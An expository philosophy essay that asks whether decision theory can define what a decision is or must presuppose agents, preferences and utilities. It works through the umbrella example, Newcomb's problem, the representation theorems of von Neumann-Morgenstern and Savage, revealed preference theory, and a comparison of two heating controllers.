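# Can Decision Theory Supply the Concept of a Decision, or Does It Presuppose Goals and Utilities?

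## What is being asked, and what goes into a decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose between options, particularly when they do not know what each option will lead to. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and psychologists all work on it. Descriptive decision theorists try to explain and predict the choices people make, while normative decision theorists try to work out which choices are rational. The best-known normative principle is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is roughly an average of how good its possible results are, weighted by their probability.

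All of this assumes that somebody is deciding something. A theory can be very good at identifying which option to choose and still leave it unclear what makes an event a decision rather than a reflex or a landslide. Decision theory may fill that gap, or decision theorists may have to bring in the notion of a decision from outside, along with goals and utilities, before they can start. To find out, we have to look at what the theory needs as input.

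### A decision problem, worked through

The usual teaching example is deciding whether to take an umbrella. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk would rather not carry an umbrella in dry weather, but would rather carry one than get wet.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
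| **Take the umbrella** | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| **Leave the umbrella** | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The rows are her *options*, the alternatives she can choose between. Decision theorists also call an option in a formal table like this an *act*. The columns are *states*, ways the world might be that her choice does not settle, and each cell holds an *outcome*, the result of an option in a given state. The probabilities are her *credences*, her degrees of belief written as numbers between 0 and 1. The other numbers, such as the 5 and the 0, are *utilities*, which are assigned to outcomes so as to reproduce her *preferences*, her ranking of options or outcomes. A *decision problem* consists of the options, states and outcomes, together with the probabilities and utilities needed to compare the options. A *goal*, such as staying dry, is a looser notion. It is a condition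 or a ranking of outcomes that a system's behaviour serves, with or without numbers.

To get the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. With these utilities, leaving it at home would be better if the probability of rain were below one half.

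It also depends on how far apart her utilities are, not only on the order of her preferences. The same encyclopedia entry repeats the example with utilities of 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking of the three outcomes is unchanged, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice is now to leave it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a verdict, but most other adjustments can change one. Decision theorists do not have to treat utility as primitive, because they have representation theorems, which are proofs that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. But they still have to assume that someone has preferences.

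### The framework and the rule

The decision table is part of a framework for describing what an agent believes, prefers and could do. Maximising expected utility is a rule for choosing that we then apply to this description, and we could apply other rules instead.

Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, gives a simple example without uncertainty. John can spend the afternoon volunteering for the Red Cross (utility 50), volunteering for Amnesty International (50), visiting his aunt (30) or volunteering for a campaign he dislikes (−50). With the same options and utilities, a maximiser must choose the Red Cross or Amnesty, while a satisficer, who accepts anything above some threshold, may also visit the aunt if the threshold is 25.

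A more famous disagreement concerns Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A predictor has put either $1 million or nothing into a closed box, and an open box contains $1,000. The chooser may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in only if she expected the chooser to take the closed box alone. Suppose her prediction is right with probability 0.9 whichever option the chooser takes, and utility is measured in dollars.

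Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the act, so taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theorists use the probability of each state regardless of the act, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the box. Taking both boxes is then worth exactly $1,000 more, however likely the million is. The two camps agree in the umbrella case because the walker's choice neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it.

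Causal and evidential decision theorists list the same two options in Newcomb's problem, taking one box or taking both. They disagree about how to weight the possible outcomes, and neither camp has to explain what makes "take both boxes" something a person can do in order to settle that. So if decision theory contains a concept of a decision, the place to look for it is the framework both camps share.

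The formalism is less helpful there than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, that is, as sets of possibilities. Exactly one act and exactly one state holds in every possibility, and no state rules out any act. These conditions still hold if we swap the acts and states in the table. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.5 to the walker's taking her umbrella. The "expected utility" of rain is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, that of no rain is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, and the rule picks no rain. Nobody would accept this as advice, because walkers do not choose the weather. But the algebra is the same either way, so that information has to come from the accompanying description. The entry says that states are outside the decision-maker's control, while acts are "in some sense, things that she can do".

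Other formalisms have more asymmetry built in. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which set the standard format, acts are functions from states to outcomes. Such extra structure may explain what an option is, or it may only record that someone has already listed the options, which is often the hard part.

### What the introductions take as given

Standard introductions to decision theory state what they assume at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent in its first paragraph as an entity, usually a person, "capable of deliberation and action". Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes agents as entities with the resources to represent, evaluate and change their environments coherently. He says a genuine decision problem also requires options, meaning actions the agent is capable of performing and equally capable of forgoing. Hansson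 describes the subject as "goal-directed behaviour in the presence of options" and leaves the choice of a standard of value to moral philosophy. For example, if a general wants to win a war, the decision theorist tries to tell him how to win it, but not whether he should want to.

Thoma states in *Decision Theory* that one can apply a formal decision theory only after representing the choice as a formal decision problem. Bradley also treats the theory's claim as conditional. If an agent frames her problem as a table of this kind, she should choose an option with the greatest expected benefit, but the theory does not require her to frame it that way.

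We probably shouldn't read too much into this. An introduction has to start somewhere, and opening with a working definition of "agent" doesn't prove that the theory couldn't have supplied one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory also describes the subject as being as much about beliefs, desires and how they cohere as about choice, so someone might hope to build decisions out of those attitudes. But the introductions do show that the usual order of exposition runs from agents and options to advice, and anyone who wants to reverse that order has to show how.

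### Three questions

It is easy to run several questions together at this point, and they may well have different answers.

One question is whether anybody can define "decision" without using "goal" or "utility", or some other term that brings them back in. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) attempts a definition without utilities. It defines a decision as an act by an agent in a specified role, who has explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will help to realise them. The act must also produce a tangible piece of information. The intentions, however, look a good deal like goals. The definition is also very narrow. It excludes animals, and according to a companion paper, *Decision Taking as a Service* (2012), making up one's mind before acting does not count as taking a decision, so the walker who privately settles on her umbrella has not taken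 one.

Whether decision theory provides the definition of a decision is a separate question from whether a decision can be defined without goals. A good definition without goals might exist but come from psychology or law, in which case decision theorists would be borrowing it. Or such a definition might be impossible because decisions and goals only make sense together. Decision theory might still be the best account of the pair, and it would then supply the concept of a decision without making it independent of goals.

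The remaining, practical question is whether one could use decision theory to find the decisions in a system that nobody has yet described as an agent, such as a cell or a circuit board. The interpretive use of the theory, as Thoma calls it, comes close. Frank Ramsey used expected utility theory to infer a person's credences from her behaviour, and David Lewis argued that interpreters can use it to infer beliefs and desires together. But these interpreters start with a person and have already separated her actions from everything else her body does.

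Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents in a causal model using a definition that does not require knowing in advance who the decision maker is or what it is optimising. Even if such a method works perfectly, it might work by detecting goals, in which case it would not settle whether the concept of a decision presupposes them. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, mathematicians have yet to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure whether a system has any.

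### Two heating controllers

Thermostats are the standard hard case in this area. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take up Daniel Dennett's puzzle about which principles could settle whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. They argue that any answer depends on choices the observer has already made, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what to count as adapting. For example, a fixed rule looks adaptive to an observer who counts every change of output, but rigid to one who notices that the same input always produces the same output. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes thermostats as agents only in a broad and metaphorical sense and sets them aside.

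Two controllers are a more useful example than one thermostat because they can do the same thing by different means. One such controller might read a room's thermometer every half hour and set the switch on an electric heater.

The fixed-rule controller turns the switch on if the temperature is below 19 degrees and off otherwise. There is nothing more to it.

The learning controller logs the temperature, the switch position and the temperature half an hour later. It uses the log to estimate the temperature that each switch position would lead to in half an hour, and chooses the position that would bring the room nearer to 20 degrees. Suppose that half an hour of heating warms the room by 3 degrees and half an hour without heating cools it by 1. At 18 degrees the estimates are 21 with the switch on and 17 with it off, so the controller turns the switch on. At 19.5 degrees they are 22.5 and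 18.5, so it turns the switch off. The two estimates are equally far from 20 when the room is at 19 degrees. With enough data, and with ties going to "off", the learning controller therefore switches exactly where the fixed-rule controller does, and someone who watched only the thermometer and the switch could not tell the two apart.

The two controllers would eventually behave differently if an electrician connected them to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Levine describes a thermostat rewired this way, which calls for more cooling as the room gets colder. The fixed-rule controller would do this indefinitely. The learning controller would make the same mistake at first, but as new entries in its log came to outweigh the old ones, its estimates would change and it would begin to leave the switch off in a cold room. An engineer wrote a number into each device, 19 in one and 20 in the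 other, and it is not obvious whether either number is a goal.

### Two ways for decisions to be missing

An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things that a description or model of the world includes. Decisions can be missing from an ontology in two ways, and the controllers can illustrate both.

An observer's description of a system may contain no decisions. A physicist could describe either controller completely in terms of temperatures, voltages and the position of a relay. A causal modeller could list the variables and draw an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Both descriptions would include the switch being on, but not the controller choosing to switch on. The observer, who may already know plenty about agents in general, then has to work out which events or variables, if any, are decisions.

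Alternatively, the system's *own* model of the world may contain no decisions, even if outsiders' models do. The learning controller's log has a column for the switch. Its engineer could mark that column as the one the controller sets, or leave it as one more measured quantity, like the outdoor temperature. The estimates would be the same either way, and a separate piece of code would still move the switch. But with the column unmarked, nothing in the model would distinguish the controller's actions from changes in the weather.

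Researchers in active inference have worked out cases of this sort in detail. Active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy, which measures roughly how badly a system's internal model fits what it senses. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) separates the theorist's description of the environment, which includes a set of admissible actions, from the agent's internal model of its surroundings. Actions can therefore appear in the theorist's description without appearing in the agent's model.

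*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) gives a more extreme example, the "strange particle". A particle here is any system with a boundary between its inside and its surroundings. In a strange particle, the states through which it acts on the world do not directly influence its internal states, so its own actions are hidden from it. Its internal states behave as if they were estimating those actions from sensations, just as they estimate outside causes. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) repeats the point that such a particle has a kind of agency, since its actions depend on its internal states, but cannot infer that it is the agent of those actions. To infer this, it may need beliefs about its own beliefs.

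In these papers, "belief" and "infer" are technical terms meaning that the internal states vary as a probability distribution over hidden causes would. Anyone who doubts that this amounts to having a model will also doubt that a strange particle has an ontology that could lack decisions.

Decisions can be missing from an outside observer's description of a system but present in the system's own model, or the reverse. A neuroscientist's description of a woman choosing a house may mention only neurons, while she sees the situation in terms of decisions. An outside observer can identify exactly which states of a strange particle are its actions, even though the particle itself cannot. The remedies also differ. The neuroscientist can borrow any concepts he likes from other sciences, but a system whose own model lacks decisions would have to derive them from its beliefs and, if it has any, its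 desires.

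## Does decision theory start from utilities or derive them?

The utilities in the umbrella table came without explanation, yet the advice depended on them. If decision theorists had to ask the walker for the numbers, their theory would presuppose utilities. The standard reply is that they only need to ask for her preferences, and can then use a representation theorem to calculate the utilities.

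### Measuring a utility with lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1944. Their agent has preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to each of several outcomes with a known probability. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, her preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

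- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if she likes A at least as much as B, she still does when each is only one possible prize in a lottery, provided the two lotteries are otherwise the same.

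They also assume that she treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries like a simple lottery with the same overall chances.

For the walker, let A be a dry walk without an umbrella, B a dry walk with one, and C a soaking. She prefers A to B and B to C. By continuity, she is indifferent between B and some lottery between A and C. To find that lottery, we gradually raise the chance of A until she is indifferent, which happens at 0.7. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) = 0.7.

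We can now predict her choice between two lotteries we never asked her about. The first gives her A with probability 0.4, and the second gives her B with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each gives her C. The first has an expected utility of 0.4 and the second 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so she should prefer the second.

We could have reached the same conclusion without mentioning utility. By independence, she is indifferent if we replace B in the second lottery with the lottery she finds equally good. She then has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of A and otherwise gets C, which is better than a 0.40 chance of A. The number 0.7 is a convenient record of one preference, and we use the axioms to work out what follows from it.

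This also explains why the two umbrella tables led to different advice. In the first, the utility of carrying the umbrella was halfway between the other two, so the first walker would be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. In the second, it was a third of the way up. The two walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order but would accept different gambles.

The end points of the scale are arbitrary. If we had given A a utility of 5 and C a utility of 1, B's utility would have been 3.8, which is still seven tenths of the way from C to A. For the same reason, we can't compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. Two walkers might both answer 0.7, although one dreads getting wet and the other barely minds.

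The method works only for people who satisfy the axioms, and many people don't. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with a pair of choices. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery 1** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **Lottery 2** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
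| **Lottery 3** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **Lottery 4** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. The same people often prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. But no utilities fit both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

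Theorists disagree about whether these people are irrational. Either way, they clearly have preferences, and they make choices without difficulty, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives them no utilities. So a person can make decisions without having a utility function of this kind.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume lotteries whose probabilities are given. The walker isn't given a probability of rain and has to rely on her own opinion, a case that Savage's theory covers. Savage takes as given a set of states, a set of outcomes and the agent's preferences over acts. He counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, even if nobody could perform it. If the walker's preferences satisfy his axioms, then there is exactly one probability function over the states, and a utility function over the outcomes that is fixed except for its zero and unit, such that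 she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

Preferences can reveal probabilities. Suppose we let the walker choose between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. Savage turns this into a definition: an agent considers one event at least as likely as another if she likes staking a good prize on the first at least as much as on the second.

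Several axioms make the definition work. One ensures that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she bets on. Another ensures that she ranks the outcomes in the same order in every state. The "sure-thing principle", which resembles independence, lets her compare two acts while ignoring any state in which they have the same outcome.

To get from "more likely" to a number, Savage also needs very unlikely events. His last axiom guarantees that we can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part would never reverse a strict preference. The parts are like tickets in a huge raffle. If the walker considers a hundred tickets equally likely, and is indifferent between staking the prize on rain and staking it on tickets 1 to 60, her credence in rain is 0.6. Once we have probabilities, we can measure her utilities much as before.

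Someone who cared about nothing would be indifferent between all bets, so we couldn't discover her beliefs from her preferences between them. Savage excludes such people with an axiom requiring the agent to prefer some act to another. But as the encyclopedia entry points out, a definition of belief shouldn't imply that such people have no opinions about what is likely. Someone who didn't care what happened to her could still think that rain was more likely than snow.

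The credence attributed to the walker is also less certain than it looks. Meacham and Weisberg mention in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the standard theorems assign each outcome the same utility in every state, but people may not value outcomes that way. Suppose the walker's actual credence in rain is 0.5, but she cares 1.2 times as much about everything when it rains and 0.8 times as much when it doesn't. When she deliberates, outcomes in the rain get a weight of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and outcomes in dry weather get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. She will make the same choices as someone who has a credence of 0.6 in rain and cares equally in all weathers, so an observer using Savage's method will report her credence as 0.6.

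The theorems differ in what they start from.

| | What the theorist takes as given | What the theorist derives |
|---|---|---|
| **Von Neumann and Morgenstern** | outcomes, lotteries with known probabilities, preferences over lotteries | a utility function |
| **Savage** | states, outcomes, acts, preferences over acts | a probability function and a utility function |

So utilities are an output, as decision theorists have claimed, but in both cases the inputs include preferences and the things the agent has preferences between. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who later proposed a rival to Savage's theory, starts from preferences too. Savage's proof doesn't explain why somebody ranks one act above another, or what makes a function from states to outcomes something a person might do. Deriving the numbers rather than assuming them is a considerable achievement, but Savage still assumes an agent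 who favours some things over others.

### Do the numbers describe the agent?

Decision theorists disagree about what the derived numbers are. Thoma's *Decision Theory* distinguishes constructivists, who think utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences, from realists, who think it is a real psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire.

Constructivists hold that decision theory derives utilities from preferences, and that there are no utilities before this derivation. This makes it hard to see what the advice to maximise expected utility could mean. A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms already follows the advice whenever she acts on them, and a person whose preferences violate the axioms has no utilities to maximise. Constructivists therefore tend to treat the theory as advice to have coherent preferences.

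Realists hold that the walker has desires of various strengths whether or not she satisfies any axioms. If she can tell by introspection how strong they are, she can calculate expected utilities without a representation theorem. On this view, decision theory starts from utilities. A representation theorem can at most help an observer measure them, and there is a well-known reason to doubt even that.

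The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented in other ways. For example, we can give the walker degrees of belief on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying her probability for each proposition by 9 and adding 1. Her degree of belief in rain is then 6.4 instead of 0.6, and her degree of belief in no rain is 4.6. These are not probabilities, even on a stretched scale, because they add up to 11, while her degree of belief in "either it will rain or it won't" is only 10. Her new rule for choosing is to subtract 1 from each degree of belief, divide by 9, multiply by the utility of the outcome and add up the results. She will make the same choices as before, so her preferences can't show that she "really" has probabilities and maximises expected utility, instead of having these other degrees of belief and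 following the other rule.

An obvious reply is that the representations describe the same state of mind in different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Zynda himself held a view of this kind, on which the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the representations share, such as her thinking rain more likely than not.

Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.4 into about −0.33, 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.8 into 3. The order stays the same, so the new numbers still fit the walker's preferences about which event to bet on. But the gap between 0.6 and 0.8, which was equal to the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, becomes three times as large. If the two descriptions are equivalent, we have to give up the idea that there is a fact about whether she thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. Yet we seem to rely on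 such facts. Meacham and Weisberg observe that you would hardly have to think before betting that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

Meacham and Weisberg object more broadly to using representation theorems as a foundation for decision theory. Some theorists use these theorems to say what credences and utilities *are*. In Meacham and Weisberg's analogy, a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller who never gets tired, but it doesn't follow that it is one. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his old preferences, an observer using a representation theorem would still attribute his old beliefs and desires to him.

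There is a lot of evidence that people's beliefs and desires don't match the derived numbers. For example, people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Even as an approximation, the numbers fit people's choices less well than other theories from psychology do. The numbers might match for anyone who satisfied the axioms, but we know of no one who does.

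One could also define "credence" and "utility" as the derived numbers. Most people would then have neither, and anyone who had them would automatically maximise expected utility, so it would be pointless to say that she ought to.

Other theorists use representation theorems to justify the rule of maximising expected utility. They argue that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences do is an expected utility maximiser. But the theorems show only that such a person can be *represented* as one. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who pours a glass of old whisky down the sink although he wants nothing more than to drink it. His behaviour fits the beliefs and desires of some puritan, but he is still acting irrationally.

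The philosopher David Christensen tried to close the gap by adding a norm that you ought to prefer staking a prize on whichever event you think more likely. But all the alternative scales keep events in the same order of likelihood, so someone whose degrees of belief follow one of these scales can obey this norm too.

Thoma defends a more modest use of the theorems. If we have independent reasons to think that agents should have probabilistic credences and maximise the expected satisfaction of their desires, we can reasonably prefer the representation in which they do. Richard Pettigrew offers one such reason. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much of it she will get. A result by Bruno de Finetti suggests that her best estimate is the probability-weighted average, because for any estimate that uses different weights, some weighted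 average comes closer to the truth whatever happens.

I think this is the most promising reply, but it helps the realist and not the constructivist, because Pettigrew's argument assumes that there is already a quantity to estimate. If it succeeds, representation theorems can help measure utilities, but the theory again starts with utilities. Constructivists can instead follow J. David Velleman, who argues that being describable by a single utility function makes a person more intelligible to herself and others, and that this gives her a reason to satisfy the axioms. His argument doesn't require the numbers to correspond to anything in her head, but it does assume that she already has preferences and wants to make sense of them.

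Meacham and Weisberg conclude that credence and utility come from the everyday notions of confidence and desire, and that psychologists will have to do a good deal of work before we can say more precisely what the two concepts are. If this is right, decision theorists borrowed these concepts rather than creating them by proving theorems.

### Expected goodness instead of preference

One might agree that a rational agent maximises the expected value of some quantity without agreeing that her preferences determine that quantity. Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that she should maximise expected goodness. He thinks that decision theorists who appeal to preferences have no acceptable account of what preferences are.

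People sometimes use "prefer" to mean "like more", but likes and dislikes often conflict, and that isn't irrational. In Wedgwood's example, the prospect of reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover might attract you because it would be illuminating and repel you because it has hundreds of pages of earnest argument. You like reading it more than not reading it in one way and less in another, so your likes and dislikes don't give you a single ranking of the two options.

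At other times "prefer" means "choose". Wedgwood rejects this sense too, because whether it is rational to choose an option can depend on which other options are available.

The remaining possibility is that preferring A to B means judging that A is better. Suppose you are 55 per cent confident that A is better than B, but think that if so it is better by only 1 unit, whereas if B is better it is better by 20. You should choose B even though you think A is probably better, because the expected goodness of A minus that of B is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 20 = −8.45. Wedgwood therefore suggests that we could say you prefer whichever option has the higher expected goodness. Preferences in this sense are transitive if your credences are coherent, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

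Wedgwood, however, compares this definition to one on which you "prefer" whatever you expect to make you more money. Such preferences would satisfy the coherence axioms too, but talking about them would just be a roundabout way of talking about money. Likewise, if your beliefs about what is good already guide your choice, we might as well leave out preference and utility.

Wedgwood also objects that the theorems all require a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, while a person, having a finite mind, cannot have infinitely many preferences. The usual response is to require only that her preferences *could* be coherently extended to such a ranking, but then the utilities may no longer be unique. If the walker ranks A above B above C and has never thought about lotteries, we can extend her preferences with any value of u(B) between 0 and 1; we could settle on 0.7 earlier only because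 she could answer our question.

Wedgwood's positive proposal also has problems. He needs degrees of goodness to multiply by probabilities, and it isn't clear how we could find out that a dry walk with an umbrella is good to degree 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern at least had a procedure for measuring utility. Wedgwood notes that it seems rational to be cautious about any kind of good we can identify before we have a theory of rational choice. For example, someone might reasonably take 4 units of it for certain over an even chance of 0 or 10. He calls the relevant value *choiceworthiness*, and we may not be able to understand this without already understanding choice.

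That may not bother Wedgwood, because he doesn't expect decision theory to explain what a choice is. He begins his paper by identifying choices, or decisions, with the mental events in which we form or revise our intentions. This is a good account of a decision, and it mentions no utilities. But it comes from the philosophy of mind, and he adopts it before asking which choices are rational.

### From choices to preferences

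If utilities come from preferences, perhaps we can also derive preferences from choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed something like this in 1938. He wanted to explain consumer demand without assuming anything about the satisfaction people get from goods. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. To be consistent, she must not buy the second on another day when she could have afforded the first. Economists call this approach *revealed preference theory*.

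A more general version uses *choice functions*. A choice function specifies which options an agent chooses from each menu, or set of available options. Suppose someone chooses tea from a menu of tea and coffee, coffee from a menu of coffee and juice, and tea from a menu of tea and juice. If she also chooses tea when all three are available, her choices fit the ranking tea, coffee, juice.

Now suppose she takes coffee when all three are available, but still takes tea when the juice has run out. No ranking fits both choices, because the first requires coffee to rank above tea and the second requires the reverse. She has violated what Amartya Sen called property alpha, which requires that whatever you choose from a larger menu, you also choose from any smaller menu that contains it.

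If an agent takes exactly one option from every menu, this condition is enough to give us a ranking. Suppose she takes *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*. Faced with all three, she can't take *y*, because she would then have to take *y* over *x*. She can't take *z*, because she would then have to take *z* over *y*. So she takes *x*, and therefore takes *x* over *z*. Her choices between pairs are transitive, and she takes the highest-ranked option from any longer menu.

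The result is elegant, and it doesn't rely on the agent's reports of how she feels. But Sen also gave an example in which someone violates the condition for a sensible reason. A dinner guest is offered a basket with one apple left. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, she would have taken this one. She therefore turns down an option from the smaller menu that she would choose from the larger one.

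Surely we have described the guest's options badly. "Taking the last apple" is a different option from "taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else". She ranks the second above taking nothing, and taking nothing above the first, which is consistent. But we can redescribe anybody's options this way. The person who switched from tea to coffee could be distinguishing "coffee when juice is available" from "coffee when it isn't". If we always allow such distinctions, no choices will ever count as inconsistent.

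Thoma describes several proposals for deciding when two outcomes count as different. John Broome would distinguish them only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other, and Philip Pettit only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about. Both proposals seem sensible for the apples. But to apply Broome's we need to know what is rational, and to apply Pettit's we need to know what the guest cares about, which is the sort of thing we were hoping to learn from her choices.

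Some of the redescribed outcomes can't be offered as alternatives to each other. Broome mentions a preference between an orange and "an apple when the alternative is a banana". Nobody can choose between these, because the alternative to the apple would be an orange, not a banana.

Indifference raises a different problem. Savage noted that when someone chooses between two things she regards as equivalent, we learn nothing about her preference from her choice. Wedgwood suggests that a chooser first identifies the eligible options and then, if there are several, picks one arbitrarily. An observer sees which option she picks but not which others were eligible.

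A man who cannot decide between a career in the army and a career in the church might remain undecided even if the army paid an extra $500 a year, though he would certainly rather be in the army with the $500 than without it. If he were really indifferent between the two original careers, he should take the army career once it is improved. On Wedgwood's account, both original careers are eligible if they are his only options. Adding the better-paid army career makes the original army career ineligible but leaves the church eligible. Whether he "prefers" the church to the original army career therefore depends on what other options he has, and no utilities assigned to the careers alone can reproduce this.

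### What the observer has to know already

Sen's guest and the would-be soldier are awkward cases. But a revealed preference theorist needs quite a lot of information even in easy ones.

Suppose we see only that the walker leaves the house in the rain without an umbrella. Before we can infer that she would rather get wet than carry one, we have to know that an umbrella was available. Even if there is one behind the door, she may think that her brother borrowed it. In that case she chose between going out without an umbrella and staying at home, and we can't infer from her choice how she feels about carrying one. If she knows the umbrella is there but hasn't looked outside and expects a dry afternoon, she did choose to leave it, but not because she is willing to get wet.

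To infer her beliefs from other choices, such as bets, we need to know that she wants the prize, as we did in Savage's case. Lewis proposed inferring beliefs and desires together, but this depends on assumptions about what a sensible person would believe and want. The interpreter also has to know which of her movements are actions. If she tripped and dropped the umbrella, for example, that would not be a choice.

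A choice function doesn't contain this information. Mathematically, it is any rule that selects something from each set. A stream that always carries off the lightest pebble in a pile satisfies property alpha, since the lightest pebble in a pile is also the lightest in any part of that pile that includes it. Sen's guest violates the condition. So if we used consistency to decide which of the two makes choices, we would wrongly pick the stream over the guest. When economists use choice functions, they have already decided that they are looking at a chooser with a menu.

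### Is a preference a state of mind?

People disagree about revealed preference partly because they disagree about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are constructs we use to redescribe how people are disposed to behave. Mentalists think preferences and beliefs are real in the way electrons and electromagnetic fields are, even though we can't observe them directly.

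The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a prominent mentalist, defines a preference as a comparison of two alternatives that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. If Sen's guest cares about manners as well as apples, her preference about the last apple already reflects both. Preferences in this sense combine with beliefs to cause choices, so the walker's beliefs can lead her to leave her umbrella behind even though she would prefer to have it with her.

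Hausman also argues that economists themselves need preferences over things that the person or company holding them never chooses between. For example, a small company may be deciding whether to open a shop opposite a large competitor. It would prefer the competitor to tolerate the shop rather than start a price war, and its decision depends on this preference. But only the competitor can choose between those outcomes, so we can't identify the small company's preference with any choice it makes.

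Behaviourism has some advantages too. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect the demand for petrol may not need a theory of what goes on in drivers' heads, and would rather her results didn't depend on one. The behavioural reading also applies easily to committees and firms, which make choices but don't obviously have feelings about them.

Critics object that preferences can't explain anything on this reading, because if preferring tea just is choosing tea, it can't also be why someone chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection presupposes the wrong account of explanation. On the unificationist account she recommends, we explain events by fitting many of them into a single pattern. One ranking might explain hundreds of a shopper's purchases this way, even if it caused none of them. But we can't infer from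 a pattern in someone's purchases what she would do if she learned that her beliefs were false, and mentalists have the advantage here.

Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes mentalism as the majority view among philosophical decision theorists. She opposes it, partly because decision theorists need extremely specific options. I might prefer coffee to tea, but not late in the evening, and not before an important meeting if coffee makes me nervous. For my preferences to be the same in every context, each option would have to include every detail that could affect them, and few of us have attitudes towards anything so detailed. Hausman answers that this is an idealisation, and that behaviourists need it too, because the choices we observe are also just between coffee and tea.

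The two heating controllers switch the heater on and off at the same times, but only the learning controller is disposed to adapt to an air conditioner. Dietrich and List define behaviourism in terms of dispositions, so a behaviourist can tell the controllers apart without looking inside them. A mentalist has to say what else a controller would need in order to have a preference, and may well conclude that neither has any.

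*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes that economists have to take an agent's beliefs into account, but only to establish which options the agent is choosing between. If a walker thinks her umbrella is at her brother's house, for example, an economist should model her as choosing between going out without it and staying at home. Thoma argues that once the options are correctly described, we can still treat the walker's preferences as facts about what she does or would choose. *The specter of revealed preference theory* (Beck 2024) examines three strategies for rehabilitating the theory and rejects them all.

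Behaviourists need a mental notion of an option but not of preference if Thoma is right, and they need both if Beck and Hausman are right. Mentalists face this difficulty too, because Hausman identifies preferences partly by their role in determining choices. On either reading, somebody has to establish what the agent could choose, and what she thought she could choose, before there are any preferences to derive a utility from.

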